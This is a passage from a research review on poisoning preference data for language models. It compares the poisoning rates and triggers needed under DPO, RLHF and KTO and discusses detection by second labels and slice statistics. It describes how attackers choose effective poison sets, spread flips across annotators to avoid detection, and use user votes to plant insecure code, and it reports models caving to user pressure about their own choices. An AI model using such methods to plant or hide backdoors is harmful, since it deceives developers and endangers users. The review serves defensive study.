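| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly, but usually did not give critical answers. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be because DPO focuses on relative preference. Suppose the log-probability of the neutral answer is −100 and that of the critical answer is −120. DPO can reverse their order by lowering the neutral answer to −140 and the critical one to −130. The critical answer is then more likely than the neutral one, but less likely than it was before. Many other neutral answers, which appear in no pair, may still be more likely than either.

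Each model was run only once, on one subject, so the exact percentages mean little, but the results differ sharply from those for the harmful-answer backdoors. One possible reason is that the harmful-answer backdoors rely on something the model can already do. A model that has learned to refuse some requests and comply with others only has to switch between the two. Adding unprompted criticism of AI to an ordinary answer is a newer behavior, and the models assigned the critical answers a much lower probability at the start.

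### Results vary more between models than between training methods

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, mostly using one pass of DPO. Both attacks used a short everyday question at the end of the prompt as the trigger.

The first attack, content injection, is meant to make the model mention a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration. The researchers poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite winning answers to mention the target. Averaged over four targets, the share of triggered answers that mentioned the target rose by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. The Yi model remained resistant even after five passes, with increases of less than 10 points on the two targets tested.

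Among models with up to 14 billion parameters, larger ones were not consistently safer or more vulnerable. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average effect rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 points at 14 billion, with a dip in between. In Llama 2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. These results don't show what makes one model more resistant than another.

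Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rises roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, their fit is

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

Here f is the share of triggered answers that mention Tesla, and r is the poisoning rate as a fraction. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies f by about 4.2. The formula gives an f of 0.06% with no poison, 0.12% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%.

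Fu and colleagues take this relationship as a sign that even a tiny amount of poison can substantially change a model. For this target, it suggests the opposite, because the frequency stays below 1% until the poisoning rate approaches 2%. The fit is also too rough to extrapolate to other rates. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, it predicts a frequency of 6% at a poisoning rate of 3%, where the measured frequency was 65%, and more than 100% at a rate of 5%.

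Their second attack, alignment deterioration, is closer to hiding among honest disagreements. The researchers used UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate quality scores, and looked for pairs of answers that were about equally good overall but differed in one quality, such as helpfulness. In 5% of the pairs, they added the trigger and labeled the answer that was worse in that quality as the winner. In the helpfulness attack, the new winners had an average overall score of 14.15 and the losers 14.35, but the winners scored 2.43 for helpfulness and the losers 4.34. An annotator could easily defend such a label as an overall preference, but not as a judgment of helpfulness alone.

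This attack lowered helpfulness scores on triggered prompts by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model. Clean models scored between 41 and 65. Truthfulness fell by 2 to 20 points and honesty by less than 12. Without the trigger, scores generally changed by less than 2 points. Flipping the labels on close calls can therefore do serious damage when the flipped pairs share a trigger. However, 5% is a high poisoning rate, and the attacker still has to write the trigger into the prompts.

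The choice among DPO-like methods made less difference. On HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, the average drop was 30.0 points for DPO, between 27.6 and 28.6 for three variants, and 22.7 for identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO always rewards the model for widening the gap between two answers, but IPO aims for a fixed gap, which may limit how much a poisoned pair can change the model. One of the three variants corrects for random label noise, using the formula given earlier for uniform noise, and it reduced the average drop by only 1.4 points. This correction assumes that errors are scattered, so it is poorly suited to flips that all share a trigger.

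In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied Rando and Tramèr's type of attack to DPO, IPO, KTO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), and questioned the robustness of all four.

### What changes without a trigger

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make Mistral harmful in general by flipping labels without adding a trigger. Even when they chose which pairs to flip, they needed to flip about 25% of the labels, which had the same effect as flipping 50% at random. They consider flipping that many labels impractical, and a developer would be unlikely to overlook it.

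The gap between 0.5% and 25% is much larger than any difference between DPO and RLHF. If 212 prompts contain the trigger and all of their labels favor the harmful answer, no honest label contradicts the poisoned ones. Without a trigger, the same 212 flips are outnumbered by more than 42,000 other labels, most of which train the model to be harmless.

Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack without a trigger sought harmful answers on all subjects, so nearly the whole dataset contradicted it. Far fewer examples would contradict an attack on a single subject, such as heaters, so it may not need 25% of the data.

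*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) provides some evidence for this from models that answer questions about images. The attack adds correctly labelled pairs, such as a picture of a green traffic light with "green" preferred to "red". It changes the picture's pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, so that training on the picture pushes the model in the same direction as teaching it to call red lights green. After training, the model makes this mistake on unaltered pictures. The attacker needs the weights of the developer's starting model to calculate the changes.

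They compared this with a simpler attack, which used unaltered pictures of the target and reversed the labels. The attack success rates for Qwen3-VL-2B were similar:

| Planted mistake | Poisoning rate | Altered images, correct labels | Normal images, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump identified as Joe Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| Red cars called blue | 5% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Red traffic lights called green | 2% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

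Models trained on clean data made these mistakes at most 1% of the time. The poisoned models still answered correctly on 85% to 98% of pictures of Biden, blue cars and green lights, so the planted behavior was fairly narrow.

Reversing labels was enough to plant a narrow mistake without a trigger, at a far lower rate than the 25% needed for general harmfulness. It worked here even though DPO had trouble producing criticism of AI, perhaps because the model only had to replace one short answer with another it already used. Jian and Yang also took the answers from the model itself instead of writing new ones.

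Neither version relies on honest disagreement to go unnoticed. Almost nobody would call a red traffic light green, so a second annotator would catch the reversed labels. The altered images pass inspection because their labels are correct and the pixel changes are hard to see. These results make a low-rate attack more plausible for advice about heaters, where the answers are longer and people do disagree, but they don't demonstrate one.

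| Experiment | Poisoning rate | Trigger | Access needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random pairs | 4% | Yes | Prompts and labels | Harmfulness of 3.43 out of 5 |
| Same, selected pairs | 0.5% | Yes | Prompts, labels and a model trained on the clean data | Harmfulness of 3.42 out of 5 |
| Same, selected pairs | 25% | No | Labels and a model trained on the clean data | Same as 50% random flips |
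| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 1.5% | Yes | Prompts and labels | 92.8% harmful answers |
| Same, reward model and PPO | 5% | Yes | Prompts and labels | Near 0% harmful answers |
| Fu and colleagues, content injection | 3% | Yes | Prompts and answers | Mentions up by 0.7 to 82 points, depending on the model |
| Same, alignment deterioration | 5% | Yes | Prompts, labels and quality scores | Helpfulness down by 21 to 58 points |
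| Wu, Hong and colleagues | 10% | None added; the subject is AI | Whole pairs | 30% and 7% negative answers |
| Jian and Yang, traffic lights | 2% | No | Whole pairs and the starting model's weights | 98% wrong answers |

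## How many poisoned labels are needed, and could ordinary users supply them?

A few hundred poisoned examples can plant a triggered backdoor in models trained on datasets of very different sizes, at least in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. It is not yet known whether the same holds for preference labels. Ordinary users could supply a few hundred ratings fairly easily, but in the main experiment that imitates them, the model rarely repeated planted facts in its own words.

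Most experiments on preference data keep the dataset at one size, so the number of poisoned pairs and their share rise together. The results then fit two very different forecasts for a larger dataset:

| Experiment on HH-RLHF | Poisoned pairs used | Needed among 1 million pairs if the number decides | Needed if the share decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO, selected pairs | 212 | 212 | 5,000 |
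| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO, random pairs | about 640 | 640 | 15,000 |
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO, random pairs | about 2,100 | 2,100 | 50,000 |

One dishonest annotator could plausibly produce 640 labels. Producing 50,000 would probably take an organization.

### 250 documents were enough at every size

The best evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. At the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter.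 They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the text for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest. In a separate test, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

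They found much the same in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate the answers it is shown. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples, the success rate roughly followed

0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues found the formula with an automated search and warn that many other formulas would fit the same range. But the raw results for another model are similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

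Souly and colleagues did no preference tuning in these experiments (no reward model, DPO or reinforcement learning), so their result does not settle how many poisoned labels an attacker needs.

The fine-tuning experiment on harmful requests also did not increase the clean data most likely to weaken the attack. For every poisoned example, the researchers always included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Only harmless examples, such as ordinary questions and answers, grew in number. If a developer doubled the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, many of the new pairs would concern the same kind of request as the attack, and most of their labels would favor the safer answer.

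Even for one model and one behavior, the number needed depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The order of the training data also matters. In Llama, a backdoor learned at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

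### Results that point to the share

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that 2,000 poisoned fine-tuning examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, which suggests that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. Rando and Tramèr's RLHF results also suggest this, since a second pass over the data did not fully make up for a lower poisoning rate.

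Other evidence that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned labels, rather than their number, is weaker than it looks. PoisonBench fits its results to the poisoning rate, but in a dataset of fixed size the rate and the number rise together, so the curve would look the same if success depended on the number. Nika and colleagues' upper bounds on the number of poisoned pairs needed grow with the dataset, but they only show how many pairs are enough, and fewer might work.

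The share is the natural measure for an attack that makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. A simple argument suggests that a should be 2. The clean model sits at the minimum of its loss, a small share of corrupted text moves its parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponent was not a whole number, which the researchers attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. Either way, adding clean text lowers ε and reduces the damage. They did not measure any backdoor.

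### What clean data can correct

Much of this conflict disappears if the effect of clean data depends on what they contain. In the heater example without a trigger, honest heater labels counteract the attack, so the attacker has to add more poisoned labels as the dataset gains more honest heater labels.

Now suppose the attacker uses the trigger HX-40. Let c be the reward model's preference for cautious heater advice, and let t be an extra preference for relaxed advice that applies only when the code appears. The relaxed answer wins on a question with the code if

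t > c

Honest labels that favor caution three to one put c at 1.10, whether there are 200 of them or 5,000. They don't affect t, because none of those questions contains HX-40. Only the poisoned pairs affect t, and all of them push it up. How far t rises depends on how often the model trains on those pairs and how large each training step is. This fits the learning rate's effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

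Training length also matters. If a developer makes one pass through the data in small batches, a larger dataset means more steps, and the model still trains on every poisoned pair once. If the developer always stops after the same number of steps, the model trains on fewer of the poisoned pairs as the dataset grows, so their share of the data matters again.

Clean data can even help the attacker. The simplest demonstration in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) uses a small image classifier. The researchers added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, labeled them all as 7, and tested the patch on digits they had never poisoned. The classifier classified 9.8% of those digits as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. When the test digits had no patch, at most 0.3% were classified as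 7.

Their language model experiments had similar results. In one, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from such data when it starts from the same weights as the model that produced it. A fresh copy trained on only those lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

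Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the learner can't tell which of them goes with the strange behavior. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the task. The model predicts that the behavior will appear after the trigger at a strength of

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively (this c is unrelated to the caution score above). With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76, but adding 100,000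 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

If preference tuning works the same way, honest labels on harmful requests would counteract an attack without a trigger but could strengthen one with a trigger. This is only a possibility, because Clarke and colleagues didn't test preference labels. The effect they found also has limits, since with 100,000 clean examples, a backdoor in Qwen3-8B still required about 500 poisoned ones, and at very low poisoning rates, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor.

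The heater calculation is also too simple, because in a real network clean data without the trigger can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, although the backdoor had formed in training that included roughly 10,000 English examples. The 100 examples were probably more effective because they came after the poisoning, and they also addressed the planted behavior directly.

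Something similar may explain why Rando and Tramèr's backdoor needed such a high poisoning rate despite its trigger, since training on untriggered prompts keeps rewarding safe answers. The poisoned share of the data could therefore matter in RLHF even if it hardly matters in supervised fine-tuning. DPO may be closer to supervised fine-tuning because it also trains on recorded answers, but no experiment described here has varied the numbers of honest and triggered pairs separately under DPO.

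Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a very simple classifier exactly to find how strong a trigger has to be at a given poisoning rate. If the classifier can't learn new features, cutting the rate by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can, the trigger only has to be about 3.2 times as strong. Seddik and Seddik describe this as consistent with a near-constant number of poisoned examples. But their calculation assumes unlimited data, so it includes the share of examples that are poisoned but not the number. It suggests why low poisoning rates are less of an obstacle in networks that learn their own features.

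### The same number can succeed or fail

Even a reliable count would not give a single threshold, because poisoning some examples is much more effective than poisoning others. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which examples they poisoned. Across three backdoors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

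In their larger tests, chosen sets did far better than the average random set of the same size:

| Planted behavior | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Random sets, average | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | 9 | 900 | 20% | 80% |
| Answering with a destructive command | 9 | 900 | 29% | 69% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 5 | 1,000 | 34% | 58% |

The effects of individual poisoned examples also aren't additive. In a smaller version of the refusal test, a chosen set of two examples had no effect, a set of three succeeded 33% of the time, and a set of four succeeded 76% of the time. Repeating the most effective example four times had no effect. So if a developer tests a few random sets of 100 poisoned examples and sees no backdoor, another set of 100 may still produce one.

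Finding the effective sets took around 1,500 small training runs for each backdoor, far more than an annotator working through a queue of pairs could do. Someone who poisons a public dataset could do these runs in advance on an open model. The sets chosen for Llama also partly transferred to other models, beating random sets on six of nine for two of the behaviors and on four of nine for the third.

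These experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern under DPO, where choosing which pairs to poison cut the amount of poison needed to about a quarter.

Muhamed and colleagues also doubled the clean data while keeping their chosen sets unchanged. Success fell to 0% when every training step averaged over the whole dataset, but reached 71% in some runs with small batches. This difference fits the point about training length. If each step uses all the data and the number of steps stays the same, doubling the clean data roughly halves the poison's weight. With small batches, a larger dataset brings more steps, and each poisoned example keeps its full weight in its own batch. But results varied a good deal between runs, so small batches did not reliably preserve the attack.

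### What 200 ratings from a user can do

Hillel and colleagues tested whether a user who could only write prompts and click feedback buttons could supply enough poisoned feedback. Their standard dataset had 2,000 ratings, including 200 from the attacker. The attacker's prompts asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and the attacker gave a thumbs-up when the false one appeared. The researchers then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO.

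The researchers planted a fictional animal called a wag, supposedly from the African jungle, and false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 stock index. They also planted a habit of writing code that doesn't check a website's security certificate, which would let an attacker intercept the connection.

| Planted content | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended answers, after |
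|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional animal | 5% | 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | Not stated | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice results are much less alarming than they look, because the test shows the model the false statement and measures only whether the model prefers it to a true one. When the researchers asked the model directly what a wag is, it answered with what it had known before training, even with datasets of up to 5,000 ratings and as much as 40% poison. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

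The training settings may explain part of the gap. For the open-ended tests, the researchers used a learning rate one-fifth as high, to keep the model from collapsing, and made three passes instead of one. But when they trained directly on the target questions with false answers, which an ordinary user cannot do, the model repeated the false claims in 93% of open-ended answers. So preference tuning can plant facts, but it is harder for a user because the model learns to favor the false statement in reply to a contrived prompt, and that preference has to carry over to ordinary questions.

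The code result is the most worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behavior a model can already produce than to replace a fact it has learned. That fits the results for DPO, where backdoors that switched a model from refusing to complying worked better than an attempt to add criticism of AI. Votes for insecure code are also easier to pass off as honest than votes for an invented animal, since an honest programmer might well upvote code that runs without noticing a missing check.

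### Dilution by honest ratings

To test whether ordinary ratings would dilute the poison, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned ratings about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. They conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, and suggest that ordinary feedback can't cancel the planted claim because most of it is unrelated to that claim.

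That is probably right for this dataset. The ordinary ratings came from UltraFeedback, a general collection that probably has few items about a stock market crash. Real users of a popular chatbot would often ask about the S&P 500, and many would downvote a false headline. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when honest ratings contradict the poisoned ones. It also measures success by multiple choice, so it doesn't show that 100 ratings would make a model generate the false news unprompted.

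The attack was much weaker under DPO. Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers, using the same prompts and 10% poison. KTO reached 65% in the corresponding multiple-choice test, although they call the DPO result comparable. They don't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but the effect is small either way. DPO also needs pairs, so a developer would have to match each upvoted answer with a rejected one before a user's vote could have any effect.

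### What the simulated users leave out

No live users took part in these experiments. A script assembled the training data from prepared statements and assigned every label. In a separate test of whether models would produce the false statement when asked to choose at random, Zephyr did so 68% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 47% and GPT-5 43%. At those rates, an attacker would need roughly 300 to 470 requests to collect 200 upvotes, which one patient person could make.

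It's much less certain that those votes would reach the training data. The simulation didn't limit how much one account could contribute, remove near-duplicates, or include a step where the developer chose which conversations to use. Hundreds of requests to pick at random between two sentences, all about the same invented animal, also look nothing like honest disagreement. A developer who reads only the rating and the answer could miss them, but a search of the prompts would probably find them.

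A company may instead add votes to other reward signals, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. That episode is the clearest real case of user ratings helping to make a released model worse, in this case by making it more flattering. But flattery probably appealed to a large share of honest voters, and an attacker with 200 votes would not have such broad support.

None of the studies discussed here documents a deliberate attack on a deployed model's preference data. The researchers ran their attacks on models they had trained or fine-tuned for the purpose. The absence of a documented case in these studies is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a planted behavior such as skipping a security check could easily look like an ordinary model error.

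## Can poisoned labels be told apart from honest disagreement?

A few hundred flipped labels barely change how often annotators disagree across a whole dataset, but they can change it a great deal within a *slice*, a group of pairs that share an annotator, a subject or a phrase. A developer with honest second labels can therefore often find the flipped ones, but only by checking the right slice.

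### Where 212 flipped labels would show

The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF has 42,537 pairs, and 0.5% of them is 212 pairs. Suppose the developer pays for a second, honest label on every pair, and assume that two honest annotators agree 63% of the time, a figure taken from the small sample that Anthropic's researchers relabeled.

A flipped label matches the second label 37% of the time instead of 63%. Each flip adds 0.26 disagreements on average, so 212 flips add about 55 and raise the disagreement rate of the whole dataset by 0.13 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves that rate by 0.23 points (one standard error), so the attack can't be detected from the overall rate.

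For a slice of m pairs that contains k flips, the expected rise in standard errors is

0.26k / √(m × 0.37 × 0.63)

| Slice | Pairs | Flips | Rise in disagreement (points) | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 42,537 | 212 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| One annotator who gave only the flipped labels | 212 | 212 | 26 | 7.8 |
| One annotator who labeled 4% of the data | 1,701 | 212 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
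| One of 20 annotators who share the flips | 1,000 | 10.6 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| Pairs with a trigger found nowhere else | 212 | 212 | 26 | 7.8 |
| Pairs with a trigger that 2,000 honest prompts also contain | 2,212 | 212 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

A developer can easily catch a single dishonest annotator who gives no honest labels, but it is harder to catch one who mixes the flipped labels into a set of 1,701. Among 350 annotators, the developer should expect one honest person's disagreement rate to be 2.8 standard errors above average by chance. If 20 annotators split the flipped labels between them, none of them stands out.

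The trigger is much harder to hide. A developer who doesn't know it can test every word and short phrase in the prompts, although so many tests will produce some large gaps by chance. With a million tests, the developer can keep the risk of any false alarm at 5% by flagging only gaps above about 5.3 standard errors. The gap for prompts containing the trigger is 7.8 standard errors, no matter how many annotators share the flipped labels.

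An attacker can easily keep the overall disagreement rate normal, but it is very hard to keep the rate normal in every slice of the data. The flipped labels must have something in common for the model to learn a specific behavior from them, and the examples that share that feature form a slice the developer could check. The attacker's best hope is that the developer never thinks to check it. An automatic search would find a phrase such as HX-40, but it might miss angry sentences worded in many different ways.

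The direction of the disagreements can be more informative than their number. In the earlier heater example, 150 of 200 honest labels favored the cautious answer, and flipping 50 of them erased that preference. If honest annotators labeled the same pairs again, they would still favor caution three to one. Their labels would disagree with the poisoned ones on about 100 pairs, instead of the 75 expected without poisoning, a rise of 3.7 standard errors. The second annotator would be the more cautious one in about 75 of those 100 disagreements, whereas honest labels would split them evenly. That imbalance is 5 standard errors, which is strong evidence even though the attack has no trigger, but only someone who thinks to compare labels on heater advice would find it.

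### What the calculation takes for granted

Honest annotators disagree more often in some slices than in others, because some subjects are harder and some annotators are less careful. The figure of 7.8 assumes a constant rate, so a developer has to expect more variation than chance alone would produce. But difficulty can't explain the disagreement in the trigger slice. Two people guessing at random would disagree half the time, and the slice's disagreement rate of 63% in 212 pairs is 3.8 standard errors above that. Only a systematic difference between the two groups of annotators would produce such a rate.

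Such a difference can have an honest cause, as with the contractor whose staff all own modern heaters. The developer can use the test to decide which labels to investigate, but not to establish anyone's motive. The test also fails if the attacker supplies some of the second labels.

Labeling every pair twice is also expensive. If the developer paid for second labels on only a tenth of the pairs, about 21 triggered pairs would have one, and the gap would shrink from 7.8 standard errors to 2.5.

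The calculation also assumes that the attacker flips typical pairs. A flip adds no disagreement on average if honest annotators are evenly split on the pair, but it adds an average of 0.96 disagreements if 98% of them would label the pair the same way. If all 212 flips fell on pairs of the second kind, the disagreement rate of the whole dataset would rise by 0.48 percentage points, or 2 standard errors. A developer could notice that rise, but only if they already knew the honest rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

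Filters that flag unusual training examples avoid the cost of second labels, but the ones Pathmanathan and colleagues tried on preference data missed most of the poisoned pairs.

### Annotators often don't recognize a changed label

A cheaper check would be to show annotators their own labels and ask whether they are correct. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested something close to this with 50 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each person compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After four of the 20 comparisons, the next page presented the rejected answer as the person's choice and asked them to explain it. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

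One participant had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

Wu found that 69 of the 200 explanations matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though the participant had not objected to the swap. Another 42 matched the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to match either. If annotators write down their reasons when they choose, a developer could look for reasons that contradict the recorded label, though many would be too vague to help.

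The experiment made swaps unusually hard to notice because the explanation page showed only one answer, whereas professional labeling tools often keep both on screen. The experiment also concerns labels that someone else changes afterwards, but a dishonest annotator would confirm their own false labels. Developers should ask people to make a fresh choice between the two answers without showing them the recorded label.

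Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI models, the newest from 2025. Each model chose between two answers and explained why. It then received a calm message written as if it had chosen the other answer. Nine models went along with this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%.

The models could still see their earlier reply, so they only had to check it to catch the mistake. When that reply gave a choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, including from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1. The paper's abstract describes this as a surge to over 50%, which makes the effect sound more general than it was. Six models caught the mistake nearly every time, whether or not the reply included reasons.

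Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the user recalled the model's choice correctly but argued that the other answer was much better, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. An AI judge that checks labels should therefore not see the recorded label either, since it may agree with whatever label it is shown. The models were also more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their original preference was weak, so this kind of checking works worst on close pairs, where an attacker has the most cover.

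### Corrupted reward models can pass ordinary tests

A developer might instead hope to notice bad labels from the reward model they produce. Wu trained reward models on all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF after flipping some of the labels at random, and tested them on another 8,552 pairs. These are the results for the smaller of two models, which has 86 million parameters:

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost (points) | Comparisons with a clean model that detected the corruption |
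|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% |

Few developers would worry about a loss of 0.9 points, but at 10% corruption the model preferred a different answer than the model trained on clean data did on 11% of the test pairs. The flipped labels may not account for all of these differences, because two models trained on the same clean data would also differ on some pairs.

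The comparisons in the last column use McNemar's test, which is based only on the pairs that two models rank differently. At 10% corruption there are about 966 such pairs, and the corrupted model gets about 77 more of them wrong than the clean model. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 31, so the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. That is often but not always enough for detection, which fits Wu's figure of 64%.

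Another test compared groups of five models and detected every level of corruption from 10% up. Wu points out that such methods need either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and that developers normally have neither. The clean reference is harder to get. Developers can pay to train more models, but if all of them learn from the same suspicious labels, none can serve as a clean reference.

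Wu tested no rates between 0% and 10%. If accuracy falls in proportion to the share of flipped labels, random flips at 0.5% would cause about four more errors on the 8,552 test pairs. A triggered attack can be even harder to detect from test accuracy, since Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models kept their accuracy on ordinary prompts.

Wu also measured the average margin between preferred and rejected answers. It halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model, and about 33% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Wu describes this as halving the reward signal, which overstates the harm. A reward model that halves every score still ranks all answers in the same order, and in RLHF this has the same effect as doubling β, so the changed rankings are better evidence of damage.

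To see whether the damage reached the final answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick the best. A clean reward model then scored the picks. The improvement over a random answer was 0.335 with clean labels. It shrank to about zero when half the labels were flipped, as it had to, because such labels carry no information.

The score each corrupted reward model gave its top-ranked answer rose as the number of candidates grew. The same would happen with a model that scored answers at random, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A rising reward therefore gives a developer no evidence that the labels were sound.

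### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels by margin instead of at random. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models and changed 40% of the smaller model's test rankings. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact and changed 23% of those rankings, close to the 20% changed by random flips.

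Honest annotators disagree most about close pairs, so poisoned labels should be hardest to spot there, but attacks on those pairs also seem to be weaker. Pathmanathan and colleagues planted their strongest backdoors by poisoning the pairs with the largest margins, and RankPoison lost more than half of its effect on answer length when it was limited to near-ties.

The experiments measured different harms. Wu flipped about 48,000 labels and counted changed rankings on every kind of request. Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned as few as 212 pairs and looked for harmful answers after a trigger. Wu's experiment had no trigger or target subject, and general sabotage and a backdoor may depend on different pairs.

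Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. That is plausible for honest labels, since a pair with a large margin soon stops affecting training. But it doesn't explain why reversing the labels on clear pairs had so little effect, because those labels should push the model hard in the wrong direction. The result held for two quite different models, but only on one dataset.

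Flips on close pairs would not necessarily have been well hidden. If honest annotators had been evenly split on each of those pairs, the flipped labels would have been as likely as the originals, and training on them should have done no harm on average. The harm was severe, so the original labels must have contained real information. If honest annotators labeled the pairs again, their labels would contain that information too, and would disagree with the flipped labels more often than with the originals.

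### A labeling error that nobody planted

Developers don't always make even simple checks. UltraFeedback, the AI-rated dataset behind some of the PoisonBench experiments, contained a scoring error that people found by browsing. According to the documentation for Notus, a small model from the data company Argilla, the team sorted the winning answers by score and noticed that some of the top ones were poor. Their written critiques were highly negative, but their scores were very high, in most cases a perfect 10.

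The team first found hundreds of such examples, and later about 2,000, in a dataset of roughly 64,000 prompts. The preference data for Zephyr, a widely used open model, had the same mismatch. According to Wu, it became known only months after the dataset's release.

As dvilasuero explains, the preferred answer changed in about half of all examples because the team stopped using the overall score and averaged several separate ratings instead. Wu attributes these changes to corrected ratings, which makes the bug sound larger than it was.

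The bad scores made up about 3% of the data, which is in the range of poisoning rates researchers have used in attacks. They were far easier to find than a careful attack would be, because each one had a critique beside it that contradicted it, and sorting by a single column grouped them together. An attacker would be unlikely to leave such an obvious contradiction.

### Honest labels can also carry a hidden effect

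Someone who decides which pairs go into a dataset can influence the model even if every label is honest, and collecting second labels would not reveal this.

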